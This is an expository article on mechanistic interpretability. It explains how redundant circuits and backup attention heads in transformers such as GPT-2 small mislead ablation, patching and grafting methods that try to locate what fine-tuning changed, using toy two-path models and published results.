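# Redundant circuits in transformer language models and the problem of locating what fine-tuning changed

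## Circuits, interventions and four meanings of "where fine-tuning acted"

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on less data and with a narrower aim, such as answering questions, following instructions or refusing certain requests. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, want to know which part of the network is responsible for a given change. They often identify the parts that matter for the behaviour before and after fine-tuning, then compare them.

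A comparison that ignores redundancy can miss a change or put it in the wrong place. A model is redundant when it contains two or more components or routes, any of which can sustain the behaviour when another is missing. To see how these errors arise, the reader needs to know what the parts are, how experiments identify the important ones, and what "place" means, since it has at least four meanings.

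### The parts of a transformer

At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a communication channel that all the components share. Each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its output back. The two main kinds of component are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head gathers information from the current and earlier positions, weighting some more than others. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12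 attention heads in each.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. Since everything enters the stream by addition, the logits are a sum over components, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write, leaving aside a normalisation step, as

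$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum_{l,h}\text{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l}\text{MLP}^{l}\Big)W_U,$$

where $x$ is the initial token vector, $l$ runs over layers and $h$ over heads. So each component has a direct contribution to the output that one can simply read off. It also has an indirect one, because later components read what it wrote. Remove an early head and the later ones receive a different input and may do something different. Most of the trouble with redundancy starts there.

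Researchers often measure a behaviour with a logit difference. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", and the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure over most others. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference. The measure also captures partial effects, whereas accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes the other. However, if the wrong name has the higher logit to begin with, any damage that brings the logits closer together looks like an improvement, so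 researchers should also check the two logits separately.

### Forms of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good responses that the developer supplies with the prompts. Preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can be used with any of these procedures and limits what they can change. It freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$.

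Real pipelines chain several of these together. Tulu-3, one of the pipelines that Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and applies SFT, then DPO, then RL with rewards for answers that a program can verify. Because "the base model" is ambiguous in such a pipeline, here it means the model just before the fine-tuning under study. The amount of training data and the size of the weight change also vary enormously. The SFT stage of Tulu-3 used 939,000 examples, while Gupta and colleagues produced a marked change in behaviour with LoRA and about 200 examples. They also report that the RL stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 changed the weights 45 times less than the RL stage of the 8-billion-parameter version.

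### How experiments find a circuit

One can draw a transformer as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component can read what another has written. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of these components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers find circuits through experiments, not by reading them directly off the weights, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on the method used. When Li and Subramani ran two automated methods on the same tasks and models, the two circuits for one task shared on average only 23% of the components that appeared in either, while circuits that a single method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

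The simplest experiment is ablation. The researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative, runs the rest of the model, and records how far the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues avoided using zero as the replacement because it is arbitrary and because later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used the average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who gave what to whom. Other researchers prefer a value that the model produced on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) relays the argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

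Activation patching builds on that last idea. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ in the landmark and nothing else:

1. Run the model on the first prompt (call it clean) and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the second prompt (call it corrupted) and save those outputs too.
3. Run it once more on one of the two prompts, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value from the other prompt. Everything downstream computes as usual.
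4. See how far the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" has moved, and repeat for the next component.

Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run, and a drop in performance means that the behaviour needed the component. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and a recovery means that the component was enough to restore the behaviour. The two methods can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron (a single unit of an MLP block) fires on the combination. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head's output is useless without "Peace" beside it, but the restored neuron already carries the result of everything before it. When components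 are alternatives, any one of which is enough, the pattern reverses and noising misses components.

Patching everything in a large model is expensive, since each edge costs a run of its own. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards, testing the edges into each node it keeps. Gradient attribution is much cheaper. A gradient records how fast the output would change under a tiny change in an activation, and one can extrapolate from that to the full replacement. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

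$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ (the task measure with its sign flipped) with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges at once.

These scores are less accurate than true patching. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) recovered known circuits well with them, better overall than with ACDC, but on a small model the scores matched true patching effects rather poorly ($R^2 = 0.27$). The scores also mislead when the loss is flat at the clean input. The gradient there is close to zero, so, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, the score understates the effect of an edge that may matter a great deal. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with EAP-IG, which averages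 the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the straight line between the two inputs. We should expect redundancy to produce this kind of flatness, because while a second route is working at full strength, slightly weakening the first hardly changes the output.

### Judging a circuit

Researchers judge a candidate circuit $C$ in a model $M$ by three properties. The first is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's performance when everything else is ablated. A faithful circuit has a small $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(\cdot)$ is average performance on the task. Hanna and colleagues rescaled faithfulness so that 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted inputs, and they looked for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. That limit on edges reflects the second property, sparsity, which is a preference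 for small circuits.

Completeness is how fully the circuit contains the parts that support the behaviour, including those that matter only when others are gone. Wang and colleagues define it by damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the whole model should leave similar performance, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. If the model copes with the loss of $K$ and the circuit does not, then the model has something in reserve that the circuit lacks. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice one samples them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a cheaper test: delete the entire circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour collapses.

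Searching for a circuit that is both faithful and sparse works against completeness. Chen and colleagues show that where several edges are alternatives, the smallest fully faithful circuit keeps exactly one of them. The search will therefore discard the other edges, because doing so improves its score.

### Four meanings of location

The most literal meaning of "where did fine-tuning act?" is where the weights changed. Given a base model with weights $\theta_0$ and a fine-tuned model with weights $\theta_1$, one can subtract $\theta_0$ from $\theta_1$ and compare the size of the difference across components, without choosing prompts or a task. However, a large change in a parameter can leave the behaviour in question unaffected, and a small change can affect it strongly. Under LoRA, the engineer partly determines the answer by choosing which matrices get adapters, since only those matrices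 can change.

"Where fine-tuning acted" can also mean where activations differ. One can find these differences by giving the pretrained and fine-tuned models the same prompt and subtracting their internal states, but a difference at layer 20 includes everything inherited from layers 1 to 19. *TuCo* (2025) describes how to isolate a layer's own contribution by feeding the same hidden state to the fine-tuned and pretrained versions of that layer and subtracting the outputs. Even then, the difference may not cause the behaviour. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, make this criticism of measures of similarity between representations, which can show where two models diverge without showing that the divergence affects the behaviour.

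One can also ask which components' ablation effects changed. For a component $c$ this is

$$\Delta E_c = \big[F(M_1) - F(M_1 \setminus c)\big] - \big[F(M_0) - F(M_0 \setminus c)\big],$$

where $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the two models. A coarser version compares lists of important components, as *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) does with the 50 nodes that have the largest causal effects. Here at last there is an intervention, but it takes place inside each model separately. Ciaperoni and colleagues object that two explanations side by side do not amount to an explanation of the change, and they want placebo controls, to tell the effect of a particular intervention from the drift that any training would produce. There is also a question of what a large ablation effect means in the first place. With EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own component-level circuit hurt the task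 only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. A component whose effect grows after fine-tuning may be general machinery on which many behaviours depend.

The remaining reading concerns which weights carry the behaviour when one transfers them between the models. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call the procedure grafting. A mask $\gamma$ of zeros and ones selects some of the parameters, and the grafted model has weights

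$$\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + \gamma \odot (\theta_1 - \theta_0),$$

that is, fine-tuned values where the mask is 1 and base values everywhere else. They look for a small mask that keeps nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. According to *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), their search starts from the parameters that moved most and then adjusts the selection by learning, so the size of the change serves as a first guess and no more than that. If selected fine-tuned weights give the base model the new behaviour, they are sufficient for it; call this a graft test. A revert test goes the other way, putting selected base weights back into the fine-tuned model to see whether the new behaviour needs the changed ones.

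Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that transferring weights can distinguish a component that extracts new information from one that merely passes it along, which patching cannot do. A patch overwrites everything that had flowed into an activation from upstream, whereas swapping weights leaves the upstream computation unchanged. However, a transplanted component takes its inputs from the host model, so a graft may fail only because the host did not supply the inputs the component needed.

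These four measurements need not agree. If fine-tuning changes only one early MLP block, comparing weights identifies only that block, but activations differ there and perhaps in every later layer. A late head whose weights have not changed may receive a new signal from the block and pass it to the output, so ablating that head has a much larger effect than before. Grafting the early block transfers the behaviour, but grafting the late head does nothing because its weights are the same in both models.

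Gupta and colleagues found something like this in real models. They studied multiple-choice questions where a hint such as "I think the answer is B" leads a model to abandon a correct answer. In three models, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. But when they copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a fine-tuned model, it followed hints about as often as before. Those weights govern only part of what a head attends to and what it writes, so the result doesn't rule out a role for the heads' other parameters. The heads matter for the behaviour, but the difference between the models seems to lie mostly outside them.

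### Why redundancy makes the comparison harder

The central claim is that redundancy can hide the changes that fine-tuning made, or make them appear to be in the wrong place, even when every individual measurement is correct. This claim rests on three premises.

There is little doubt that models contain redundant routes, but it is less clear how common they are across behaviours and models. The best-known examples are backup heads, which matter little in an intact model and much more once the primary heads are removed. Chen and colleagues report that the alternative routes they detect typically serve the same function.

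Testing one component at a time also understates what each component in these routes contributes, because when one is ablated, another makes up for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists redundant circuits among the reasons to combine patching with ablation and other tests. The backup may compensate only partly, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which it made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving the other 30% visible.

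The last premise, that comparisons of two models inherit the error, is the least obvious. $\Delta E_c$ is the difference between two effects measured with the same flawed test, so the errors would cancel if fine-tuning left the redundancy unchanged. But if fine-tuning strengthens a spare route, ablating that route still has almost no effect, because the primary route compensates. The comparison therefore shows no change in the route whose weights changed. Ablating the primary route now has less effect than before, because the spare route compensates better, so the comparison shows a change in a route whose weights stayed the same.

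## A two-path example in which single-component tests mislead

A small constructed example shows how a set of correct ablations can lead to the wrong conclusion about fine-tuning. It doesn't model any real network, but one can check every number in it by hand. Two paths, A and B, feed a single output

$$y=\min(1,\;a+b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of the paths and $y$ is the strength of the behaviour. Because of the cap at 1, once one path supplies 1 the other adds nothing. In the base model $a=1$ and $b=0$. Fine-tuning changes the weights of B and nothing else, and afterwards $b=1$. Ablating a path sets its contribution to zero.

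| Value of $y$ | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 |
| Without A | 0 | 1 |
| Without B | 1 | 1 |
| Without A and B | 0 | 0 |

The effect of ablating A is 1 before fine-tuning and 0 after it, so $\Delta E_A=-1$. The effect of ablating B is 0 both times, so $\Delta E_B=0$. A researcher who relies on these figures will conclude that fine-tuning changed only A, when in fact it changed only B. The figures mislead because the effect of ablating a component also depends on what the rest of the model can do without it.

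Removing A before ablating B reveals the change. In the base model, the output is already 0 without A, so ablating B has no effect. In the fine-tuned model, ablating B lowers the output from 1 to 0. Fine-tuning has therefore raised the effect of B, given that A is gone, from 0 to 1. Work on backup heads in GPT-2 small relies on a similar conditional score. The drawback is that one has to know which part to remove first, and the heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs.

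Automated circuit search has the same problem. Chen and colleagues built the same function into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, writing the cap as $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. ACDC, which deletes edges one by one, found only one of the two heads, and which one depended on the search order, while gradient attribution found neither.

In the two-path example, fine-tuning adds B as a second working path and leaves A working. If an ACDC search of the fine-tuned model tests A first, removing A causes no loss, so the search deletes it permanently. B is then necessary, and the search returns only B. If it tests B first, it returns only A. In the base model, it returns A in either order. Comparing the results before and after fine-tuning can therefore wrongly suggest that the behaviour moved from A to B or that nothing changed, depending on the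 order used.

Averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does, comes closer to locating the change. Suppose that both contributions shrink in proportion as the input moves from clean to corrupted. In the fine-tuned model, $a+b$ falls from 2 to 0, and the gradient is 0 for the first half of the move and 1 for the second, so each path scores one half. In the base model, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Comparing the two models now shows B's score rising by one half, but it also shows A's score falling by one half, even though A's weights did not change.

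Denoising does even better. It starts from a corrupted run, in which both paths contribute 0, and restores the value that one path has in the same model's clean run. Restoring B leaves the output at 0 in the base model but raises it to 1 in the fine-tuned model, while restoring A raises it to 1 in both. Denoising therefore correctly identifies B as the path that fine-tuning changed, whereas noising identifies A.

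### A backup that stays silent

A small change to the example defeats denoising as well. Let $s$ be the information that the behaviour depends on, with $s=1$ in the clean prompt and $s=0$ in the corrupted one. Path A passes it on, so $a=s$ unless someone ablates A. Path B supplies only what A has failed to supply:

$$b=w\,(s-a),$$

with $w=0$ in the base model and $w=1$ after fine-tuning. In an intact run on the clean prompt, $a=1$ and $b=0$ in both models. Every activation is the same, so a comparison of activations finds nothing. The outputs under ablation are those in the table above, and the comparison of ablation effects again puts the change at A.

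Denoising fails because B's value is 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs, so copying the clean value over the corrupted one has no effect. Forcing $b$ to 1 doesn't help either, because overwriting an activation bypasses the weights that fine-tuning changed and produces the behaviour in both models. It shows that a signal from B can drive the output, but not that B has learned to produce one. Ablating B after removing A still works, with an effect of 0 before fine-tuning and 1 after it. Subtracting the two sets of weights would also single out B, but wouldn't show what the new weights do.

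Philosophers of causation know both versions of the example. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory associated with David Lewis, on which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without either one of the rocks, so by this test neither counts as a cause. This case, called overdetermination, matches the version in which both paths are active. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first and breaks the bottle, the test still misses it as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle had she missed. This case, called preemption, matches the silent backup. Ablation and patching apply the counterfactual test to one component at a time, so they can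 miss causes in the same two ways.

Mueller claims that under preemption, a simple ablation finds the primary component and misses the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially. In the example above, B compensates fully, so ablating A in the fine-tuned model has no effect. With $w=0.7$, ablating A would have an effect of 0.3 and ablating B would still have none, as Mueller describes. A comparison with the base model would still be misleading, because the effect of ablating A falls from 1 to 0.3 while the effect of ablating B stays at 0.

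Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they already know and see which others start to matter. With overdetermination, they have no such starting point and may have to search over sets of components. No one can test every set, so Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, along with ablating components where they are active and injecting high activations where they are not. This is good advice for finding possible causes within one model, but it isn't enough for comparing two models, since the injection at B gave the same result before and after fine-tuning.

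A quick search that misses a few components may give a biased picture. Mueller argues that some kinds of behaviour may have more redundant mechanisms than others, in which case the search would selectively miss those kinds. The same bias would affect a study of fine-tuning, because the changes it overlooked would not be a random sample of what training changed.

### When fine-tuning teaches something new

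So far the intact model has behaved the same before and after training, but researchers more often study fine-tuning because the behaviour changed. Suppose the base model lacks some behaviour, the fine-tuned model has it, and training altered both A and B. The obvious experiment is to build hybrids of the two models, as Nief and colleagues have done with real models that learned new facts.

Let $v(S)$ be the strength of the behaviour when the parts in $S$ have their fine-tuned weights and all others have their base weights. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) uses the same notation for inputs, where $v(S)$ is the network's output when the variables in $S$ keep their values and the rest are set to baseline values. Here $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(A,B)=1$, and one has to measure $v(A)$ and $v(B)$, the values for the two hybrids.

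The graft test and the revert test on A then measure a graft effect $g_A$ and a revert effect $r_A$:

$$g_A=v(A)-v(\varnothing),\qquad r_A=v(A,B)-v(B).$$

The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate grafts do not add up to:

$$I=\big[v(A,B)-v(\varnothing)\big]-\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]-\big[v(B)-v(\varnothing)\big].$$

Subtracting one effect from the other gives

$$r_A-g_A=v(A,B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)=I.$$

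The same holds for B. A disagreement between a graft test and a revert test on the same part is therefore a measurement of the interaction, and neither test has to be faulty. When the parts are redundant, the graft has a positive effect and the revert has none. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* describes its index of pairwise interaction in similar terms, as the change in one variable's importance caused by the presence of the other.

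A researcher who wants one number per part might use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It is the average of what a part adds over all the orders in which one could install the parts. With two parts there are two orders. A adds $g_A$ when it goes in first and $r_A$ when it goes in second, so

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(g_A+r_A)=g_A+\tfrac12 I.$$

The table below gives these quantities for three simple cases, in each of which A and B play the same role.

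| Case | Graft effect | Revert effect | Interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part suffices | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both parts are needed | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| The effects add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value of each part is 1/2 in every row, because the parts are interchangeable and their values must add up to the total change of 1. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the Shapley value for input features as dividing each interaction equally among its members. Here, adding A's share of the interaction to its graft effect lowers the result from 1 to 1/2 where either part suffices and raises it from 0 to 1/2 where both are needed.

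But the cases differ for someone who wants to undo the new behaviour. Reverting A alone leaves the behaviour intact if either part suffices, removes it if both are needed, and halves it if the effects add. The loss of information matters because researchers use such scores to decide what to remove. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads by the formula above, extended to sum over all pairs but no larger groups, and prunes the heads with the lowest values. It computes the scores from the entropy of the heads' attention choices rather than from hybrids of two models, but the averaging has the same consequence.

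The identity also holds for larger models, with B replaced by $R$, which stands for everything other than A. Four models are enough to compute the graft effect, the revert effect and their difference for A, whereas exact Shapley values for $n$ parts require all $2^n$ hybrids. The difference combines A's interactions with many parts, so a redundancy with one part can cancel a dependence on another.

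Averaging over prompts can similarly hide the structure. If either part suffices on half of the prompts and both are needed on the other half, the average graft and revert effects are both 0.5 and the average interaction is 0, as in the additive case. It is therefore better to compute the interaction for each prompt before averaging anything.

The choice of measure matters too. Suppose each part adds 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, with or without the other part. Whether one part is enough to make the answer correct then depends on where the base model starts. If it starts at −1, either graft raises it to +1, so by accuracy either part suffices. If it starts at −3, one graft raises it only to −1 and two raise it to +1, so by accuracy both parts are needed.

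### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The same algebra applies to noising and denoising if $S$ is the set of components that keep their clean activations. Noising A corresponds to the revert test because it removes A while B remains, and denoising A corresponds to the graft test. If either component suffices, noising A has an effect of 0 and denoising A has an effect of 1. If both are needed, noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0. If their effects add, both methods give nonzero effects.

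Chen and colleagues make this pattern the basis of a classification. They consider a receiver (a component that reads from several others) and its senders:

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is active.
- In an OR gate, one active sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own share.

Their first corollary is that noising recovers AND and ADDER gates completely but not OR gates, while denoising recovers OR and ADDER gates completely but not AND gates. Their second is that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness under their deletion test needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate, because losing one sender disables an AND gate.

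Noising misses some or all of an OR gate's senders, depending on the search method. A greedy method such as ACDC deletes senders until one is left, which then looks essential. EdgePruning, which learns a mask over the edges by optimisation, also keeps one sender, and which one it keeps depends partly on the mask's initial values. Gradient attribution scores each edge while all the others are active, so it keeps none.

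Such arbitrary choices make circuits unstable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits from GPT-2 small with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For EdgePruning circuits of 5,000 edges on the task of naming who received the drink, pairs disagreed on average on about 510 more edges with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined. So two runs of the noising method on the same unchanged model disagree on at least that many edges on average. A researcher who ran it once before and once after fine-tuning would find hundreds of changed edges even if training had not changed the model.

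To fix this, they run the search in both directions and compare the results. They put edges that only noising finds in the AND class, edges that only denoising finds in the OR class, and edges that both find in the ADDER class. This at most doubles the computation. The two circuits should be similar in size, because a much larger noising circuit includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and these end up in the AND class.

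Combining noising and denoising yields more complete circuits. On the same naming task, deleting a 5,000-edge circuit found by gradient attribution with noising reduced accuracy to 0.29, while deleting a combined circuit of equal size reduced it to 0.09. Denoising alone achieved 0.13, so most of the gain came from the edges that noising overlooks. With ACDC the improvement was smaller, from 0.26 to 0.21, as one would expect of a method that already keeps one edge per OR gate. With gradient attribution, the noising circuits lack OR edges altogether and were much less faithful than the combined ones, so a faithfulness test would reveal the omission. With ACDC and EdgePruning, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so the test would not have revealed the missing edges.

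The gates also match earlier findings about the heads. The senders of an AND gate usually have different functions. Induction heads, for example, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They need input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that attend to the previous token. The senders of an OR gate typically share a function and tend to sit close to the receiver in the network. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this classification to models during fine-tuning. They translate circuits into Boolean formulas because simply intersecting two circuits gives biased results when components are interchangeable.

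The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges found in GPT-2 small depend on the search method at least as much as on the model, so they are not a reliable measure of its redundancy. Chen and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of the three types with ACDC and clearly fewer OR edges with gradient attribution. With EdgePruning, AND and OR edges were both scarce, and ADDER edges made up 57% to 60% of the 5,000-edge circuits on the three tasks they tried. Matching the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits also affects the counts. If the two circuits contain the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. Chen and colleagues match the sizes approximately, which pushes the AND and OR counts towards equality in any model and leaves only the overlap free to vary.

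### How well real networks fit the gates

Effects in a neural network come in degrees, unlike the all-or-nothing outputs of logic gates, so Chen and colleagues tested how well the gates fit. They removed one or two edges into the same receiver in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained, using KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). In the table below, the interaction is calculated from the other columns using the formula above.

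| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge kept | Neither kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 or 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The fit is remarkably close, partly because Chen and colleagues had sorted the edges by interventions on the same model and task, so an edge whose removal did visible damage was unlikely to land in the OR class. The table shows that such gates exist in GPT-2 small, but not that they make up most of the network. In the same experiments, the ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than either of the other classes. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme cannot capture other relations, such as XOR, where two senders cancel out if both are active.

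Results are more mixed when heads are not sorted beforehand. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) computes synergy minus redundancy for all 45 pairs of ten attention heads with known roles in GPT-2 small. Positive values mean that two heads mostly depend on each other, and negative values mean that they can mostly replace each other. The extremes are +0.193 and −0.226, and both pairs include the same induction head (number 5 in layer 5), which works together with one head and duplicates another. Redundancy is therefore a relation between components, and labelling a single head "redundant" omits which head it is redundant with. The most redundant pair combines an induction head with one that detects repeated tokens, so looking for backups only among heads of the same type would miss it.

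Mueller considers the objection that overdetermination is a problem for binary notions of cause, while networks are continuous. Mueller replies that several components may still push a later one towards a plateau, where removing any one of them makes little difference. Researchers also make graded effects binary themselves when they set a threshold for admitting components to a circuit. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, which leaves each with a measurable effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later measured provide some of the missing evidence, though in a small model and for edges into a single receiver.

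Partial redundancy is still enough to distort a comparison. Raise the cap in the original example from 1 to some $c$ between 1 and 2, so that $y=\min(c,\,a+b)$, and again let fine-tuning change $b$ from 0 to 1. In the fine-tuned model, ablating either path now costs $c-1$. In the base model, ablating A costs 1 and ablating B costs 0. Hence

$$\Delta E_A=c-2,\qquad \Delta E_B=c-1.$$

With $c=2$ the effects add, and the comparison correctly shows a change of 1 at B and none at A. With $c=1$ the comparison is entirely wrong. With $c=1.3$, the remaining path makes up for 70% of A's contribution, the level of compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite for real backup heads. The comparison shows a change of −0.7 at A and +0.3 at B, so ranking components by the size of the change puts A, the untrained path, first. If A is removed first, ablating B has an effect of 0 in the base model and 1 in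 the fine-tuned model for every value of $c$ from 1 to 2.

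## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers have to find redundancy in a real network by experiment, because no formula shows it. The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject, whose name occurs twice. A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

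### The heads that name Mary

Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out roughly this procedure. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

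To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refined form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held every other attention head at its original value so that the replacement could reach the logits only directly. This caused a large drop in the logit difference for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). On average, these heads give 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

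Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, including the correct answer. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would avoid a high training loss when those predictions are wrong.

### Removing the name movers

The circuit had several heads of each type, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the damaged model, they found other heads writing Mary's name. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, and admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary.

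Four of these eight backup name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like the original name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. The remaining two attend mainly to "John", one to its first occurrence and one to its second.

An ordinary faithfulness test would not have revealed the backup heads. The full circuit reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, and a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers does about as well. The two circuits perform differently in the completeness test, when a whole class of heads is removed. Even the full circuit is incomplete. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference and the model's differ by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

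In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%, compared with a drop of about 0.18 from 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with an average and used 15 sentence templates, whereas Gong and colleagues set the output to zero and used one template. The choice of prompts must account for the different starting points, because both were measured before any heads were removed. Zeroing a head also deletes the constant part of its output, which could increase the loss. Neither paper varies one setting at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. In both experiments, roughly nine tenths of the logit difference remained.

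Gong and colleagues also removed the backups, both alone and together with the name movers. The logit differences below are the intact value minus each loss they report.

| | Backups present | Backups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers present | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| Name movers removed | 2.29 | 1.27 |

Removing the eight backups lowers the margin for Mary by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 when they have been removed. The interaction, by the formula used for the two-path example, is 2.57 − 2.27 − 2.29 + 1.27 = −0.72, so the two groups can partly replace each other. They don't fully explain the preference for Mary, because about half the original margin remains when all eleven heads are removed.

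### Which heads make up the loss

Gong and colleagues report the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference for the same experiment, and these suggest that the eight backups do only about half of the repairing.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |

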